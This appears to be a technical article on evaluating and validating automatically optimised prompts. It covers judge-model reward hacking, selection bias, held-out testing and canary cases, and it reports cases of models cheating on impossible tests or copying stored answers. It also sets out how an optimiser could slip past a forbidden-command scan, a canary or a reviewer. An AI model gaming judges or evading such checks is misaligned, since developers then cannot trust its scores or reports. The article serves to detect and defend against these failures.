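A judge model with no expected answer to compare against is especially easy to exploit, because an answer that only looks right can score well. In an early demonstration, Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 revise college application essays using scores and comments from a second instance of the same model. Over five rounds, the judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, whose ratings fell in the last round. An instance that saw only one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones, so the shared history of revisions seems to have inflated the judge's scores. The problem was smaller with GPT-4.

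*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured a much larger gap by training a model's weights. A small Qwen model answered school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, judged its own answers and learned from the verdicts. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at only about 20%. A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though acceptance had to be unanimous. Selecting the answers a judge rated highest, with no training, produced a similar pattern in programming and competition mathematics, so a prompt search could have the same problem.

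The size of the gap follows from two kinds of judging error:

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × FNR

FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The gap can never exceed 1 − accuracy. At 20% accuracy, the limit is 0.80, and Zhou measured a gap of 0.74. If the executor is right 95% of the time, the gap is at most 0.05, so it can be largest on difficult tasks.

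Asking the judge to work through the problem while it could see the answer it was judging didn't help much, as it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% under commit-first judging, where it had to commit to its own answer before comparing the two. This method resembles the matchers that Chandak and colleagues tested, except that the judge's own answer replaces the reference. If the judge works independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate.

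Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested what happens when the judge does make the mistake. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight short Python programs in each of 12 rounds, and each round started from the best two programs of the previous one. Half of the score came from tests that the search could use and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests then checked whether the programs worked. The search revised programs instead of prompts, but like prompt search, it kept whatever scored well.

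The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each of two runs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. Two other tasks showed no gap between score and hidden test results, because Sonnet solved them from the start.

| Task | Ordinary judge | Commit-first judge | The judge's own recorded solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping or touching intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 | Correct |
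| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 | Wrong |

On the interval task, the faulty programs merged 1–2 with 3–4, although those intervals don't touch. The ordinary judge cited the line responsible as a reason for a perfect score. Commit-first judging eliminated the problem because the judge had first committed to a correct solution.

Commit-first judging made things worse on the duration task. The judge's own solution accepted badly formed durations that it should have rejected, so programs with the same fault matched it. The search now exploited the judge's errors instead of the way an answer looked. In one run, the final programs scored 0.99 but passed an average of 66.7% of the hidden checks, the same share as the judge's solution. The other run recovered to 95.8%.

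To anticipate this with little compute, Gozel proposes having the judge solve each task several times and checking its solutions against the hidden tests. Opus failed the duration task in all three attempts and solved the interval task in only one of three. Because the judge commits to a single solution for the whole run, the perfect result on the interval task may have been partly luck. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task every time and was rarely fooled on it even as an ordinary judge.

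Commit-first judging is still uncommon. Gozel examined the default judges in eight popular evaluation frameworks and found 24 judges for tasks where the judge could commit to an answer first. None did so, and nine were instructed to work through the problem with the answer in view, which Zhou had found ineffective.

The company doesn't need a commit-first judge for the notice periods, because a program can compare each extracted period with the expected answer. If it wanted to optimise on contracts that nobody has labelled, it could first test the judge by having it extract the periods from a few dozen labelled ones. If the judge regularly misread periods in calendar months, a search that used its scores would tend to select prompts that misread them in the same way.

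## Checking that a gain is real

If a judge misreads calendar months, the scores from inside the loop can't reveal the error, because the search has already favoured prompts whose outputs that judge scores highly. To find out whether a prompt is better, a developer needs examples the search hasn't used and a scoring method it hasn't optimised for. It is easier to set these aside before the search begins than to find them afterwards.

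### The order of work

For the notice periods, the work could go in this order:

1. Split the contracts into feedback examples, a validation set and a held-out test set. If one contract supplies several clauses, keep them together.
2. Run the starting prompt on the held-out set, save its outputs, and write down what result would justify releasing a new prompt.
3. Decide what the optimiser may see. It needs the inputs, outputs and feedback from the feedback examples. It should see no validation or held-out examples, and the executor should have no access to stored answers.
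4. Run the search with the model and settings that the product will use.
5. Read the winning prompt. Delete copied cases and any instruction that games the score, then rerun the validation set on the edited version.
6. Run the final prompt once on the held-out set. Score its outputs and the saved ones with the usual metric and with a second evaluator.

If the prompt fails the final test on the held-out set and the team revises it, the held-out set has influenced the search and become another validation set. The next test then needs new examples.

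Testing on new examples reveals gains that came from luck or from copying answers into the prompt. For example, if a prompt states the notice period in the Northgate contract, a second evaluator would still approve the answer for that contract because it is correct. The prompt's failure to generalise shows up only when it is tested on other contracts.

A new evaluator exposes faults in the metric that testing on new examples would miss. Under exact match, the prompt that always answers "30 days" would win again on any new set with the same mix of periods. An evaluator that converts number words to digits would score the "30 days" prompt below one that reads every clause correctly but writes the periods in words.

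### Why the best of ten prompts looks too good

Validation scores are biased upwards because the loop uses them to pick a winner. Take a prompt with a true accuracy of 60%, tested on 50 examples. The standard error of its score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069, or about 7 points

Suppose a search produces ten equally good prompts. If the errors in their scores are independent and roughly normal, the highest score will be on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. With a standard error of 6.9 points, that is about 11 points. The winner will appear to be right about 71% of the time but will score about 60% on new examples.

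The table gives the average bias, in points, for other numbers of prompts and examples under the same assumptions.

| Equally good prompts | 50 examples | 200 examples | 800 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10.7 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 17.4 | 8.7 | 4.3 |

Four times as many examples halve the bias. Trying more prompts increases it, but slowly.

Real searches usually have a smaller bias, because related prompts tend to fail on the same examples. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the 11-point bias would shrink to about 7.5. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) measured the bias for a related problem, choosing which worked examples to put in a prompt. With 64 candidates and 64 validation examples, the winner's score was too high by 2.3 points for one model and 2.8 for another, well below the theoretical limit of 18 on the average bias. Across 30 combinations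 of the number of candidates, M, and the number of validation examples, k, the bias grew with √(log M / k).

A developer can estimate the bias for a search by simulation, as *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* does for its DeepSeek runs. The method takes the winning prompt's score minus the starting prompt's score on each validation example, and shifts these differences so that they average zero. It then flips their signs at random to simulate a prompt that is no better than the starting one, simulates as many such prompts as the search tried, and keeps the best. Repeating this 20,000 times shows how much gain luck alone would produce. All figures below are in points of the score that each search used.

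| Search | Validation gain | Typical gain from luck (median) | Gain that luck exceeds 5% of the time | Test change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | +1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | +0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | +6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | +6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | +4.4 |

SkillOpt and GEPA both gained 6 points, but only GEPA's gain held up in the simulation once it accounted for how many candidates each method tested and on how many examples. SkillOpt tried 20 edits on 50 examples, while GEPA fully validated only three prompts on 100.

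The simulation treats the candidates as independent, so it is a rough guide. A large validation gain can also reverse on the test set for other reasons. With a Qwen model, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on its HotpotQA validation examples and lost 3.2 on the test set. No simulation exists for that run. Its starting score on the validation examples was 62.0%, while the plain starting prompt scored 82.2% on the test set. The search may have fixed a kind of error that was common on the validation examples but rare on the test set.

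### What pairing and larger test sets buy

Both prompts should be tested on the same held-out examples. Examples where both prompts lead to a correct answer, or both to a wrong one, then cancel out, and only the remaining examples affect the comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this in general because it makes a test more sensitive without extra computation.

Pairing the two prompts' results on each problem can make the estimated gain more precise, as it did for the GEPA prompt for Qwen on MATH-500. Qwen solved 22 of the 250 test problems only with the new prompt and 3 only with the old one, a gain of 19 problems, or 7.6 percentage points. The standard error of that gain is 1.9 points with pairing and 3.0 points if the two scores are treated as coming from separate samples. Without pairing, the test would have needed about 2.4 times as many problems to be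 equally precise.

Small gains still need large sets. If D is the share of examples on which exactly one prompt is right, a test that should detect a true gain δ 80% of the time, at the usual 5% threshold, needs about

n = 7.84 × (D − δ²) / δ²

examples. With disagreement on 20% of examples, that is about 150 for a 10-point gain and 620 for a 5-point gain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also gives formulas for related examples, which carry less information than separate ones. Suppose 200 clauses come from 40 contracts, five from each, and the results within a contract have a correlation of 0.5. They are then worth only about 67 independent clauses.

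A small development set can hide large differences between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two sets of optimised prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their accuracies on 120 held-out examples differed by 8.34 points. Across the 17 runs in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* that returned an edited prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on test, about a third less. Three of the 12 runs that improved on validation got worse on test, by one example each.

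The gap can also be negligible. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) refined its prompts on 150 clinical notes, checked them once at the end on another 150, and found little difference between the two sets of notes. However, it measured agreement between sets of extracted answers, so the result is only weak evidence about accuracy.

*TextReg* (2026) points out that an optimised prompt may do well on a held-out set from the same source as the training data and still fail on harder or slightly different tasks. If the company expects contracts from new suppliers, it should reserve all contracts from some suppliers for testing.

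### GEPA gains that vanished on new consultations

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to rewrite a language model's instructions for checking medical notes. Software can draft a doctor's notes from a recording of the consultation, but it sometimes leaves out an important fact, such as an allergy. The language model, which was the executor, had to spot these omissions by comparing the note with the transcript.

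The main measure used pairs of notes that were identical except that one lacked a fact. It was the share of pairs in which the model scored the incomplete note lower. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50%.

In the last of three campaigns, in August 2026, Fox and colleagues used 45 consultations for feedback, 20 as an acceptance set for choosing prompts, and 47 as a held-out set. They split the data by consultation because notes from the same consultation share a transcript and a list of facts. GEPA optimised two prompts, one for checking a note against a list of facts and one for judging the whole note at once. The table gives the winning prompts' gains over the starting prompts, in points, with 95% intervals.

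| Prompt | Acceptance set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Fact checker | +5.2 (−4.2 to +16.2) | −2.3 (−7.4 to +2.7) |
| Whole-note judge | +7.3 (−7.0 to +25.0) | +0.4 (−12.6 to +13.3) |

Neither gain was distinguishable from chance, even on the acceptance set. The new fact checker ordered eight pairs better than the old one and three worse, a difference that chance would produce fairly often (p = 0.23). The held-out result rules out a gain of more than about 2.7 points for the fact checker, but the interval for the whole-note judge still includes a 7-point gain. Three runs of that judge's starting prompt on the held-out pairs scored between 53.1% and 64.9%, so a single run could hardly have shown whether its gain was real.

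Their release rule was to write a prompt file only if the winner beat the starting prompt on the main measure on held-out data. They released neither prompt, even though the whole-note winner was nominally 0.4 points ahead, so they evidently wanted more than a higher score. A team that applied the rule literally would release about half of the prompts that are no better than the starting prompt, because chance would put them ahead. Requiring the whole 95% interval of the paired gain to lie above zero would cut that to about 2.5%.

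Without a separate acceptance set, a prompt's false-alarm rate can look lower during the search than it is on new consultations. The first campaign used the same 22 consultations for feedback and for choosing the prompt. The winning prompt raised a false alarm on 2 of 22 complete notes (9%) during the search, but in 49 of 224 judgements of complete notes (22%) on new consultations.

That prompt later proved useful under different settings. It told the model to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but the campaigns had run every candidate with the model's reasoning turned off. With reasoning turned on, the unchanged prompt rose from 54.6% to 66.9% on the held-out pairs. A search under settings that use less compute than the product's can therefore reject prompts that would have worked, as well as accept ones that won't.

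### Reading the prompt and changing the evaluator

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to optimise the two prompts of a system that searches documents and writes reports with citations. They used 24 questions for feedback, 24 for validation and 500 for the final test, with no topic in more than one set. The reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.202 on validation but only 0.079 on the test. Two more searches gained 0.130 and 0.112 on the test, so the improvement was real but much smaller than the validation gain. Held-out scores like these show how large a gain is, but reading the optimised prompts may show where it came from.

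Lumer and colleagues read the winning prompts and found that training questions with their answers made up 52% of one and 39% of the other. The inflated validation gain more likely came from choosing the best of seven candidates using 24 noisy scores than from these copied answers. The validation questions covered other topics, so the answers could hardly have helped there, and even on the 24 training questions themselves, the prompts gained only 0.090.

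The copied answers were still worth removing, since they doubled the length of the prompts and could have exposed confidential data. On 100 test questions, a version without them gained 0.047, compared with 0.083 for the version with them. The difference was within the noise, so the answers may have helped a little or not at all.

Some specific instructions are valid rules rather than copied cases. Wahi suggests asking whether a rule would still be correct if every example were replaced. A limit on contract length passes this test if it comes from the company's policy, but fails if the optimiser inferred it from three contracts that happened to exceed it. The wording may be the same in both cases, so the reviewer has to know where the limit came from.

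Reading the answers that changed also helps. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* examined the 18 MATH-500 problems that DeepSeek got right only with GEPA's prompt. Without that prompt, the model had run out of space before answering 12 of them and had given the right value in the wrong format for the other six. None of the 18 showed the model correcting faulty mathematics. The gain is useful in a product that needs complete, readable answers, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning.

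The second evaluator can be a program, a judge from another model family or a person. It can score saved outputs, so it needs no new executor runs. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) used judges from other families to rescore outputs from ten of its method's prompts and ten of a rival's. Its prompts stayed ahead, so the original judge's preferences didn't explain the whole lead. Lumer and colleagues rescored 12 tasks with a judge from another company and found a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges. Twelve tasks are too few to show which figure is closer to the truth, but there is no sign in these results that the original judges inflated the gain.

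A gain can be much larger under one judge than another, as it was in the law-exam experiment by Elganayni and colleagues. Judges from different families can also share the same blind spots, as the panel in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* did. Wahi therefore advises stating what an independent evaluation measures instead of treating it as the truth. For the notice periods, a lawyer could read 50 pairs of old and new answers in random order, without knowing which prompt produced each answer.

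### Wahi's safeguards and what they caught

Wahi's production system automates several of these checks. One model diagnoses failures, another drafts a change to the prompt, and a third, the reviewer, decides whether the change looks sound. Before the reviewer sees a change, a program rejects it in any of these cases:

- It adds more than one example.
- It makes more than two edits to the instructions, or five if the diagnosis called for restructuring.
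- It tells the executor to read files, browse, run commands or call outside services.
- It breaks the prompt's parsing or changes the required output structure.

The reviewer can't overrule the program. When both accept the change, the system reruns the training examples and restores the old prompt if the pass rate falls.

The system sets aside a fixed set of held-out examples at the start and never shows them to the models. After each round it reads only the overall held-out pass rate, and it warns if the training score rises but the held-out score doesn't. This prevents the models from copying the held-out examples, but anyone who uses the held-out score to choose a prompt turns the held-out set into a validation set.

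The last safeguard is the canary case, a test case that a run can pass only by cheating. Wahi discovered the idea by accident, when a badly written test case required the executor to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. The runs that copied stored answers passed it, which exposed the copying. For the notice periods, a canary could be a clause that specifies 30 days, with "43 days" as its stored answer. An executor that answers "43 days" has almost certainly seen the stored answer. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) applies the same principle to programming tasks and found that leading models often passed them by cheating. A canary should stay out of the feedback examples, because the optimiser would treat it as an error to fix.

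Over about fifty rounds on ten suites, Wahi's checks rejected or reversed 13 changes:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The training pass rate fell | 6 |
| The change told the executor to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| A run passed an impossible case | 1 |

The reviewer had approved all six changes that lowered the pass rate, including one that took a suite from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is good evidence that a model can't judge a prompt just by reading it. The two rejections for too many examples are less impressive, because the optimiser's instructions allowed three examples and it hadn't been told that the program allowed only one. The record doesn't show how many bad changes passed the checks or how many good ones were blocked.

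Wahi's best evidence of a real gain comes from a suite of 100 cases, with 81 for training and 19 held out. The written policy allows at most eight held-out cases, so this run must have used another setting. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 on the held-out cases, and Wahi thinks gains this similar are unlikely to be a coincidence. But 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged suite could move the result by one case, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence by itself. Most of the other held-out sets had four to eight cases, and Wahi compares them to a smoke alarm.

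Several faults can pass every automatic check. The instruction to open each explanation with terms the judge scores highly was a short edit that left the output format intact, and it would raise a held-out score from the same judge. If labels are consistently wrong in one direction, the held-out set will have the same error. The scan for forbidden commands recognises only the phrasings on its list, and an executor could copy most of the stored answers but not the canary. The optimiser gets up to three attempts to pass the reviewer and keeps a record of the objections, so it may learn to satisfy the reviewer without improving the prompt.

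### What validation costs

Checking prompts uses far more tokens than writing them. In Wahi's 100-case run, diagnosing the failures, drafting the change and reviewing it took about 15,000 tokens, while running the suite took about 45 million. The obvious way to save money is to validate fewer prompts.

Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Explore More, Validate Less*, separated the search for prompts from full validation. Their method first builds a pool of 100 prompts using only training examples. A revision enters the pool if it beats its parent on three examples, and it can then become a parent itself. Once the pool is complete, the method fully validates 20 of the prompts and returns the best. In the same comparison, GEPA had a budget of 30 full validations. With 300 validation examples, this came to 6,000 scored runs for their method and 9,000 for GEPA.

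They tried two ways of choosing the 20. One picked prompts at random but always included the starting prompt. The other used a small neural network to predict each prompt's score from its text, and favoured prompts unlike those already validated. The table shows average test scores on five benchmarks, in percent.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 19.4 | 41.4 |
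| GEPA, 30 validations | 21.3 | 43.0 |
| 20 chosen at random | 22.0 | 45.2 |
| 20 chosen with predictions | 22.8 | 45.7 |

Choosing by prediction and choosing at random each did better in five of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, so the prediction has little certain benefit. Random choice ended with a lower score than the starting prompt in two of the combinations.

The saving applies only to validation, and building the pool takes additional executor runs. In a separate timing comparison with 20 validations for each method, Zhou and Cheng's method took less total time than GEPA in eight of ten cases. They didn't compare the methods at equal total compute.

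Validating fewer prompts does little to reduce selection bias. At 60% accuracy with 300 examples and independent errors, the best of 30 equally good prompts scores about 5.8 points above its true accuracy, and the best of 20 about 5.3. If the team used the 3,000 saved runs to test the 20 prompts on 450 examples each, the bias would fall to about 4.3 points. The team would still need a separate held-out set to measure the gain.

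### Symptoms and next checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Training score up, held-out score flat | Lucky selection, copied cases, or a held-out set too small to show the gain | Calculate the paired interval, search the prompt for names and answers, and repeat the search with another random seed |
| Score up with one judge, flat with another | The prompt suits the first judge's taste, or the second judge misses a real improvement | Have a person compare old and new outputs blind, starting where the judges disagree |
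| Perfect score | The executor can read stored answers, the scorer accepts everything, or the examples are too easy | Check the canary, remove access to stored files, and give the scorer some wrong answers |
| Score up on every set, but one answer has become much more common | The prompt bets on the most frequent answer | Break the score down by expected answer and change one fact in some inputs |
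| Large gain after a change of format | More outputs parse, or the parser gives unreadable ones a favourable default | Compare the share of unreadable outputs and read the answers that changed |
| Score suddenly falls to zero | The scorer can't handle a new output structure | Score a few outputs by hand before rejecting the prompt |
| Held-out score up, results in use flat | New kinds of input, or different model settings | Test recent examples with the product's exact settings |
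| Two runs of the same prompt differ by as much as the gain | Random variation in the executor or the judge | Repeat both prompts several times and add examples |
| No revision beats the starting prompt | A strong starting prompt, feedback that misses the fault, or leaked answers that already give a perfect score | Read the failures by hand and try one manual correction |
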